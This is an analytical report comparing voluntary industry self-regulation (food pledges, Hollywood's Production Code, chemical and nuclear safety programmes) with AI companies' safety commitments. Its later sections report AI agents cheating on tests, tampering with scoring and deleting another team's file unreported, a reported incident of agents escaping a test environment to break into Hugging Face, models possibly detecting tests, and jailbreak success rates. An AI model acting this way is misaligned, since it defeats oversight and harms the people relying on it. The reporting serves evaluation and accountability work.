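National surveys also suggest a slowdown, with average salt intake at 8.1 grams a day in 2011 and 8.0 in 2014, according to Sustain's *Decline in sodium to be taken with a pinch of salt?*. The cause is less certain. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre argued that progress had stalled because many people dislike unsalted food, and doubted the link between salt and stomach cancer. Companies had presumably made the easiest cuts first, so the decline might have slowed under any system. Laverty and colleagues had no comparison with a similar country that kept strict oversight. Their study is decent evidence that looser supervision did harm, but weaker evidence of how much harm it did.

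### The American calorie pledge

In 2010, 16 large American food and drink companies, including Coca-Cola, Kellogg and PepsiCo, promised to sell 1 trillion fewer calories a year by 2012 and 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015, compared with 2007. Researchers at the University of North Carolina, funded by a health charity, found that the companies sold 6.4 trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, or about 78 fewer per American per day. That was more than four times the reduction they had promised for 2015.

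That margin is a reason to doubt how much the pledge achieved. The companies measured their progress from 2007, three years before they made the promise, so any decline in between counted towards it. A recession had changed what families bought, and Americans were already drinking less sugary soda. When the same researchers looked at purchases by families with children and allowed for the economy and earlier trends, they found little sign that the pledge had sped up the decline. Products and sales had changed, but the pledge may have added almost nothing to that change.

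### Hollywood's Production Code

In March 1930 the major film studios' trade association adopted the Production Code, which set rules for what films could show rather than a numerical target. For instance, it forbade nudity and said that criminals must not win the audience's sympathy. It also banned relationships between black and white characters and any reference to homosexuality. The Code's history is evidence about how to enforce a private rule, whether or not the rule is a good one.

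For four years the studios widely ignored the Production Code. The association's staff read scripts and asked for changes, but a studio that disagreed could appeal to a panel of producers from other studios, who might soon want the same leniency for their own films. The Depression had cut cinema attendance, and sex and violence brought people back. In *Baby Face* (1933), for example, a young woman sleeps her way to the top of a bank.

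In 1934 Catholic leaders organised a boycott, and the studios feared that the federal government would start censoring films. The association set up a stricter office under Joseph Breen, a Catholic journalist and publicist, and stopped letting studios appeal decisions to rival producers. Its members agreed not to distribute or show any film without the office's certificate, with a $25,000 fine for violations.

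The ban mattered more than the fine because the five largest studios owned most of the big city cinemas where new films earned much of their money. A producer without a certificate had almost nowhere to recover the cost of an expensive film, so Breen's office could demand changes to a script before shooting began. The rules were largely the same as in 1930, but studios now toned down new films, cut scenes from old ones before showing them again, and gave the cartoon character Betty Boop a longer skirt.

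The studios lost this power after the Supreme Court found in 1948 that their control of cinemas broke antitrust law. Over the following years they had to sell their cinemas, and independent owners could then book any film that drew a crowd. In 1953 United Artists, a distributor that owned no cinema chain, released *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy that Breen's office had rejected for its light treatment of seduction. That film and *The Man with the Golden Arm*, a 1955 film about heroin addiction, both made money without a certificate.

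Once films could reach cinemas without a certificate, the association had to relax the Code, and in 1968 it replaced the Code with age ratings. The loss of the family audience to television also contributed to the change, as did a 1952 Supreme Court ruling that weakened the threat of government censorship by giving films free-speech protection.

### Why some of these agreements worked

The cases differ in four ways that might explain their results: whether the agreement set a numerical target, whether the public could follow progress, how much each product cost to change, and whether someone could keep products that violated the agreement off the market.

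| Case | Countable target | Public monitoring | Low cost per product | Control of distribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Yes | Yes, for each company | Yes | No | Target met |
| European carbon dioxide promise | Yes | Yes, but no target for each company | No | No | Target missed |
| Sugar in food | Yes | Yes | Only for some foods | No | 3.5% instead of 20% |
| Salt, 2003–2010 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Steady fall |
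| Salt, after 2011 | Yes | Weaker | Less so, after the easy cuts | No | Slower fall |
| Calorie pledge | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Target met, perhaps with no additional effect |
| Production Code, 1930–1934 | No | No | No | Not used | Widely ignored |
| Production Code, 1934–1948 | No | No | No | Yes | Widely obeyed |

Countable targets and public monitoring help, but they aren't enough, because the European carmakers and the British food companies had both and still missed their targets. Complying cost the American carmakers less. Basic emergency brakes were fairly cheap, and a carmaker was unlikely to lose customers by fitting them. In the terms of the two-company game, the cost of keeping the rule (c) and the sales at stake (s) were both small, so the embarrassment of a low place in a yearly table was enough to make the carmakers comply. A company that made its chocolate less sweet while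 its rivals didn't might lose far more.

The Production Code worked for the opposite reason. Obeying it could mean giving up a popular film, but a studio that released the film anyway could lose nearly all of its earnings. The levy was milder, but it also changed companies' financial incentives, because a company that kept its old recipe had to pay the levy regardless of what its rivals did.

Eight rows are too few to separate the effects of four causes, and people are more likely to study agreements that produced good figures or failed obviously. I put most weight on comparisons within one industry, where fewer other things changed. Hollywood's rules were almost the same before and after 1934, but studios followed them far more closely afterward.

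### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some AI commitments resemble the braking pledge. A handful of companies build the most capable models, much as 20 carmakers supplied nearly the whole American market. Machine-readable marks on images are also cheap to add, and outsiders can check for them, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did. Publishing each company's results in a yearly table would cost little and might work as well as the carmakers' table did.

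AI distribution resembles Hollywood's because most customers reach models through a few cloud services and app stores. Those businesses could refuse any model that lacked an independent safety certificate, as the studios' cinemas refused films without a Production Code seal, but the White House Accord doesn't ask them to. Such a refusal couldn't stop people from using models with open weights. Competition law might also prevent it, as in 1948, when the US Supreme Court ruled against the studios.

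The comparison between cars and AI is weakest when it comes to measuring whether safeguards work. American drivers have about 2.2 million rear-end crashes a year, so researchers could compare cars with and without the automatic brakes, and they found that the brakes cut these crashes by half. Researchers can't do the same for biological attacks planned with a model's help, because such attacks are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence of whether the safeguards work. Companies use test scores instead, but these often can't settle whether a model is dangerous, as Anthropic found with biological risks.

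A numerical target can also mislead once companies have a reason to meet it. Drinks companies stopped cutting sugar just below 5 grams, and European cars did better in laboratory tests than on the road. An AI model might also detect a test and manipulate the result.

Another difference is that a fixed test for AI models could be out of date within months, whereas the carmakers had more than six years to meet a standard that NHTSA considered too low by the end. An AI agreement would therefore need someone with the authority to raise its standard regularly. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet for this purpose, but the British salt programme shows the risk of leaving companies to supervise themselves.

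Another difference from AI is that emergency brakes protect the person who buys the car, who may pay extra for them. NHTSA doubted that its ratings would spread pedestrian detection as quickly, because it protects people outside the vehicle. The same problem applies to the gravest AI risks, which fall mainly on people other than the buyer.

Some AI failures are common enough to count, such as the cases where models being tested reached outside systems. If every signatory of the Accord published these incidents each year, using the same definition and reporting how much its models were used, outsiders could see which companies were improving. The companies would need an independent check on the figures, because otherwise a firm that looked harder for incidents would appear to have the worst record.

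## Monitoring and penalties in the chemical and nuclear industries

The carmakers' pledge on emergency brakes needed no penalty, because the brakes were fairly cheap and anyone could count how many cars had them. Preventing a chemical leak or a reactor accident costs more, and outsiders can't easily tell which companies do it well. The American chemical and nuclear industries each set up a safety programme after a disaster damaged the reputation of every company in the industry. Chemical companies assessed their own work, while nuclear companies inspected each other.

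### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except for people who lived near a plant, the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

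In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, started Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices for areas such as emergency planning, waste and customers' safe use of products. The codes specified practices without setting the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices.

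Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. At first, according to Nash in *Industry Codes of Practice*, only the consultant who added up the figures knew each member's progress. From 1996 the association contacted the slowest companies and urged them to do more, and some reportedly resigned. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

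### Whether members polluted less

American factories have had to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals to the government since 1987, so researchers could judge the programme without relying on the companies' self-assessments. King and Lenox used the reports of 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect from its size and line of business:

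relative emissions = E − (α + β₁s + β₂s²).

Here E is the plant's weighted emissions and s is its size, based on its number of employees. King and Lenox estimated α, β₁ and β₂ separately for each branch of the industry in each year. A positive result means a plant is dirtier than others like it.

The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, so they had much to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But they also worked in dirtier branches of the industry and polluted more than similar companies. Once in the programme, they improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 the average non-member's yearly reduction in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's grew by about 2.

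The evidence on who joined is stronger than the evidence that members improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in improvement between members and nonmembers was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so members were probably getting cleaner, but no faster than nonmembers.

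If companies join Responsible Care because they are struggling with pollution, slow progress afterwards may reflect the kind of company that joins rather than the effect of joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if Dow Chemical comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs it less because it has to do some of the work anyway. If it joins, its Louisiana plant enters the programme too, although the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change that plant's emissions. Comparing plants whose membership differs for such reasons gives a fairer estimate of the programme's effect. For companies with only one plant, they used facts such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible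 Care began.

Their final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up the company's others. If it does, the estimate makes the programme look better than it was. The size of the effect is uncertain, because an earlier draft of the paper found that air pollution per employee rose 7–9%, and only in some versions of the analysis. Neither version of the paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

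Members seem to have done better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was 0.66 per 100 plants, so the benefit may have been much smaller.

A company has its own reasons to prevent accidents, which damage its property and raise its insurance costs. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, add that closer attention from managers can prevent some accidents, whereas cutting pollution requires new equipment and may bring no profit. In the two-company game, the cost of keeping the rule (c) was probably low or negative for accidents and high for pollution. Signed reports and pressure from other chief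 executives may therefore have been enough to get companies to prevent accidents but not to cut pollution.

### Outside audits with little effect

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after the change, using non-members to allow for industry-wide trends, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

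One likely reason is that auditors checked management systems, not results. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in an earlier draft of the emissions study, explain that certification required a company to have a process for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. A dirty plant with good procedures on paper could presumably pass. The White House Accord's audits have a similar weakness, since they check whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

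That can't be the whole explanation, however. The draft also cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard on which the association modelled its certification. Both found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones, even though ISO 14001 doesn't set emission limits either. Responsible Care may have had less to add by the time audits began, because laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities in 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

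### Why poor performers want the label

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argues that membership works like insurance. After an accident, a company can point to the codes as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Companies with the worst records are most likely to need this protection.

Suppose the label is worth 8 to any company, and living up to it costs a clean company 3 and a dirty one 12. If inspectors keep out companies that don't comply, the clean company joins and gains 5. The dirty one stays out, because joining would cost it 4 more than the label is worth. If nobody checks, the dirty company can join, change nothing and gain 8, a problem economists call adverse selection. The clean company is also tempted to abandon the work once it has joined, because it would then gain 8 instead of 5. Economists call this moral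 hazard.

In theory, the label should lose value as the public learns what members are like, and clean companies should eventually leave. King and Lenox found no sign of this by 1996. Lenox suggests that a few large companies, such as Dow and DuPont, gain so much from the industry's reputation that they keep supporting the programme even when others exploit it.

The label does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up Responsible Care. The programme may therefore have given its members much of what they wanted without making them pollute less.

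Chemical distributors ran a stricter programme. Nash reports that their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to let an outside firm review their environmental policies, and later removed nine more for refusing on-site audits. The distributors had a commercial reason to accept these rules, because manufacturers in Responsible Care were already auditing them and could stop doing business with any that failed an audit.

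Lenox also describes a comparison of four trade associations' programmes, covering more than 4,000 firms. The programmes with a history of expelling members avoided attracting dirtier companies, and the others did not. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion made the difference, but the result is what we would expect if the insurance argument is right. A company that leaves or is expelled can still pollute as before.

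### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A panel set up by President Jimmy Carter had recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The title of the main history of the institute, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the companies' dependence on one another. Another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, even the best operators.

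INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, and many of its inspectors work at other companies' plants. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, describes a visit in which 20 evaluators spent two weeks following employees as they worked. The team identified five strengths and two areas for improvement. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 4. According to IBEW, the electrical workers' union, one Arkansas plant went from a reported 3 to a 1 in two years.

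INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives at a private annual conference but doesn't publish them. The head of a badly run company has to face people whose businesses could suffer if its plant had an accident. Secrecy probably makes employees more willing to admit problems to inspectors, but it also prevents the public from checking how strict INPO is. INPO's board has consisted almost entirely of chief executives of the companies it inspects, according to a report INPO filed with the government.

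A poor grade also costs money, because reactor owners insure their plants through a company they own together, which considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Under federal law, if a serious accident causes more damage to the public than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must help pay the rest. Companies therefore have a direct financial interest in how well others run their plants.

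The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, can impose a much larger penalty by closing a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet" because the threat of its involvement gives INPO's private criticism more force.

Government and industry pressure can combine, as it did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO, which had criticised the plant for years, then wrote to the owner's board of directors and blamed senior managers. The company's two top executives soon left.

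### How much INPO improved safety

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and more than 90% in 2020. Over the same period, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to fewer than one. Frequent shutdowns are a sign of faulty equipment or poor operation, so the plants were running better. Output is a weaker measure of safety, because a company can also raise it by postponing repairs.

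It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. Every American nuclear operator belongs to it, which solves the problem of poor performers choosing whether to join but leaves researchers no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and from the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. The industry's trade association, NEI, credits the operators, the NRC and INPO together in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020).

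INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten nearly all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage, which had been growing for years.

The evidence that INPO works is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care didn't reduce pollution. But INPO's design addresses the main weaknesses of Responsible Care. Its inspectors watch people work, its grades reach the people who can put pressure on a poor performer, and an operator can't escape the regulator by leaving INPO.

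### Whether competing companies could copy INPO

After an explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig caused an oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar institute for offshore drilling. One option was to pass the institute's safety evaluations to insurers and regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The commission titled its report's chapter on the industry "Safety is not proprietary".

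Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* supported the idea but pointed out obstacles. Oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear operators and would worry about revealing trade secrets. Joint action by their executives also raises more concern under competition law than cooperation between regulated utilities does.

These objections apply at least as strongly to AI. For INPO's first two decades, most of its members were regulated utilities with no competing electricity suppliers in their areas. A company that closed a reactor for repairs lost output, but its customers couldn't move to a rival. In the two-company game, s was close to zero and h was very large, so each company had good reason to follow the rules even without a penalty.

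INPO has survived the arrival of competition in many electricity markets, which suggests that it doesn't depend on its members being monopolies. But electricity is the same whichever plant it comes from, so an operator can't win customers by building a more impressive and riskier reactor. AI companies can win customers with more impressive and riskier products, so embarrassment in front of other chief executives would probably not be enough to restrain them. A larger penalty would have to come from insurers, major customers or a regulator.

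AI companies would also need inspectors who don't work for their rivals, such as the outside groups that OpenAI has already allowed in. A nuclear engineer who visits another company's plant may learn a better way to maintain a pump, and the host loses little, but an OpenAI researcher who inspected Anthropic's training methods could learn something worth a great deal of money. The companies could still show the inspection grades to each other's chief executives, as INPO does, but the Accord doesn't require them to share audit results with outsiders.

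## What AI signatories did and how much the commitments caused

Researchers have mostly judged how well AI companies keep their safety promises by what the companies publish about themselves, because no body like INPO grades them. Even high marks wouldn't prove that the promises changed anything, because a company can promise to do what it already does.

### Scores for the White House commitments

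*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company red-teams its models internally and whether it limits access to model weights to staff who need it. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it met that indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count.

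The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores for individual promises varied just as widely.

| Promise | Average score | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got full marks |
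| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do |
| Research societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Share information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share private information with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Seven companies showed that they do this internally |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
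| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

A company scored zero if the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it may still have acted. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. The promise to protect weights also made little sense for signatories that largely don't develop models. The 17% figure is therefore a poor measure of how easily someone could steal a model.

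The paper is also inconsistent about that figure. Palantir gets full marks for protecting weights in the paper's detailed scores. That would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero, but weight security would still rank last.

Among the eight companies that make sound or images, the average score for marking that content was 84%, still the highest for any commitment. But a point can mean less than it seems. Companies have a commercial reason to describe what their models can do, even without a commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

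The scoring took a lot of judgment. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, compared with about half if they had scored at random. The whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises, which also lets companies score themselves generously. Salesforce, for example, credited itself with rewarding outsiders who find flaws, but didn't say whether its reward programme covered its AI systems, so the researchers withheld the point.

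### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, name the twelve that have: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six other signatories had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung, which also signed, appear in neither group. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

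Stelling and colleagues then rated the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase like "may consider".

Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores are very low, but the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A framework that copied the best passage on each criterion from any of the twelve would score 54%, which is a more useful comparison because it reflects what AI companies have already managed. The companies did especially badly on saying how much risk they would accept, where none reached 25%. Seven had nothing on internal audit.

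The ratings cover an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

A rating of a document can't show whether the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual public report on a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing such results. An earlier draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and the final framework, published in August 2025, omitted the thresholds.

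Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas for the summer 2026 index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. They used evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June. Besides documents, the evidence included safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered.

The table puts the three sets of marks side by side for ten companies.

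| Company | White House promises, to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Text of framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety practices, June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
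| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

Wang and colleagues gave credit for meeting a minimum, while Stelling and colleagues compared companies with an ideal, so the lower scores in the second column don't mean that companies got worse.

Mistral signed at Seoul and came last in the index, below Alibaba (D−) and DeepSeek (F), which didn't sign. But the index is unsuitable for measuring the effect of signing, because signing can itself improve a company's grade. One of the 37 indicators concerns the Seoul commitments, and others concern the G7 and European codes.

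### How often AI agents cheat

Testing the products avoids some of these problems. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The company writes the tests and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test of how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, cheat on ordinary work. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and ran each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, crosses a boundary it should respect, or reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report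 it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI, now part of SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These are eight of the 20 models in the test. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results.

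Google's three models differ by a factor of nearly eight, although all were made under the same public commitments, so the commitments alone can't explain the gap. Differences in training probably matter more. The 2023 White House commitment on testing may not cover Flash models, which are Google's faster, cheaper ones.

Differences between companies match the document scores more closely. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in the cheating test, and the two companies also lead all three sets of document scores above. xAI's Grok did badly on the test, and xAI's documents also scored badly. A company with a large safety staff can presumably write a better framework and train a more honest agent, whether or not the framework influenced the training.

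The older commitments also don't mention cheating. The White House Accord comes closer because it covers how models behave, but the companies had signed it only nine weeks before Gray Swan published its results, and the first deadlines were still to come. The results are more useful as a baseline for measuring the Accord's effects later.

Gray Swan's tests of misuse match the promises of 2023 and 2024 more closely. In its test of safeguards against biological weapons, a single attempt to get forbidden help worked 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. In a public contest in November to break 24 models, 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded, compared with 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments, so a customer can infer little from a company's signature alone about how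 well its model resists attack.

### An invented example of the additional effect

A commitment's additional effect is the part of a change that would not have happened without it. Nobody can observe what a signatory would have done if it hadn't signed, so researchers estimate it, usually from companies that didn't sign.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 AI companies sign a promise to let outsiders test their models before release, and 20 others don't. Before the promise, eight signatories (40%) allowed outside testing, and two years later 14 (70%) do. Among the other companies, the number rises from four (20%) to seven (35%).

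A press release might point out that signatories are twice as likely as other companies to allow outside testing, 70% against 35%. But they were twice as likely before they signed. The signatories' own gain of 30 percentage points is a better measure, though some of it would probably have happened anyway, because companies that promised nothing also gained 15 points. Economists subtract one gain from the other, a method known as difference in differences:

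(70 − 40) − (35 − 20) = 15 points.

With 20 signatories, 15 points is three companies. If three chief executives had decided otherwise, the whole effect would vanish.

The estimate assumes that both groups would have gained the same number of points without the promise, but other assumptions are also reasonable. Outside testing grew by 75% in each group, from eight companies to 14 among the signatories and from four to seven among the others. If the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the promise, the promise had no effect. Counting the companies that refuse outside tests makes the promise look more effective, since their number fell from 12 to six among the signatories but only from 16 to 13 among the others. Researchers should choose the measure before seeing the results so that they don't pick the one that gives the answer they prefer.

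### Why even 15 points may mislead

The larger problem is that things other than the commitments also affect the two groups. Every row of this table has the same outside-testing figures as above, so the method always estimates an effect of 15 points, but the real effect on signatories differs from row to row.

| What else happened | Signatories' gain without the promise | Real effect on signatories |
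|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affected the groups differently | 15 points | 15 points |
| Signatories had already planned to expand outside testing | 25 points | 5 points |
| Other companies copied the signatories, which accounts for 10 points of their gain | 5 points | 25 points |
| A new law added 12 points among signatories and 4 among others | 23 points | 7 points |

In the second row, careful companies signed because the promise suited them. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in the White House commitments. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 had an average score of 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Two extra months can hardly explain the difference, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. The researchers suspect that the July group's existing practices fitted the promises better. That group also helped shape the text, which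 would have made a good fit more likely, while later signatories mostly just accepted it.

In the chemical industry, by contrast, dirtier companies tended to join the Responsible Care programme, which may have made its effect look worse than it was.

The more non-signatories copy signatories, as in the third row, the more this method understates the commitment's effect. If the signatories' tests become so normal that customers expect them from every firm, the commitment has improved testing in both groups, but the subtraction removes the improvement they share.

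Incidents and laws distort comparisons between signatories and other companies when they affect one group more. A law for the largest developers falls mostly on companies that have also signed commitments, so a researcher who ignores the law will credit the commitments with its results. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Those revisions are therefore poor evidence that voluntary commitments change what companies do.

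OpenAI's low cheating rate is hard to attribute to the Accord because an incident two months before the company signed could also explain it. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, looking for answers to a hacking test, InternetUA reports. OpenAI tightened its monitoring in August, signed the Accord in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The incident gave OpenAI strong reasons to make its agents behave, whether or not it signed the Accord.

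The published scores don't include the four numbers that the invented example starts with. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, on a single date after they signed. Their automated search covered everything since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn a point for something it did six months before it made the promise. The researchers who studied chemical plants had yearly emissions for both members and non-members. AI companies publish nothing comparable, and because nearly every large Western developer has signed some commitment, there are few similar non-signatories to compare them with.

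### Evidence that would show more

One way around these problems is to look for changes whose timing only the promise can explain. The safety frameworks promised at Seoul come closest to meeting that test. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reports that only four companies had published one by September 2024, and another 13 had promised to do so by February 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, over half of them that year. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which hadn't signed at Seoul, published none.

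Several of these frameworks probably exist because of the Seoul promise, since companies such as Cohere and Naver had none until they faced a public deadline. It is much less clear that the frameworks changed any products. Stelling and colleagues found that the wording often leaves outsiders unable to predict what a company would do, and a framework that permits nearly any decision can't have forced a company to change its products.

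Companies take longer to change products than to publish documents, so it is harder to tell from the timing whether a commitment caused a product change. A company helps negotiate the text for weeks before signing, and may start work during that time so that it has something to announce at the signing. It may also need a year to build what it promised. A sudden change in every signatory's next model, with no change at similar companies outside the agreement, would still be good evidence that the commitment had an effect.

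Dated internal plans would be better evidence of whether a promise changed what a company did. Suppose a launch plan from June has no outside testing, the company promises outside testing in July, and the August version of the plan includes three weeks of it. If a memo attached to the August plan gives the promise as the reason, there is little doubt that the promise caused the change. If the June plan already included the three weeks, the promise didn't change the plan, even though the company kept it and would get full marks on any rubric. Outsiders rarely see such plans, but auditors working inside a company could. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after signing that explains what they did differently because of the promise. Such a report would be far more convincing if an auditor had checked it against plans from before the signing.

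There is also stronger evidence that a promise had an effect when a company accepts a delay, a higher computing bill or lost customers to keep it, without a law, lawsuit or buyer requiring this. Describing a model's abilities is weak evidence because the company gains publicity from it. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers are therefore still the best public example of an effect, although that promise was the company's own and not part of a joint agreement.

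Researchers can also compare how one company acted where it had made a promise and where it hadn't. OpenAI, for example, had promised to watermark images but not text. It marked images, but held back its text watermark until European law required one. This comparison removes differences between companies, such as staff, budget and competitors, but not differences between products, such as how many users a watermark might drive away.

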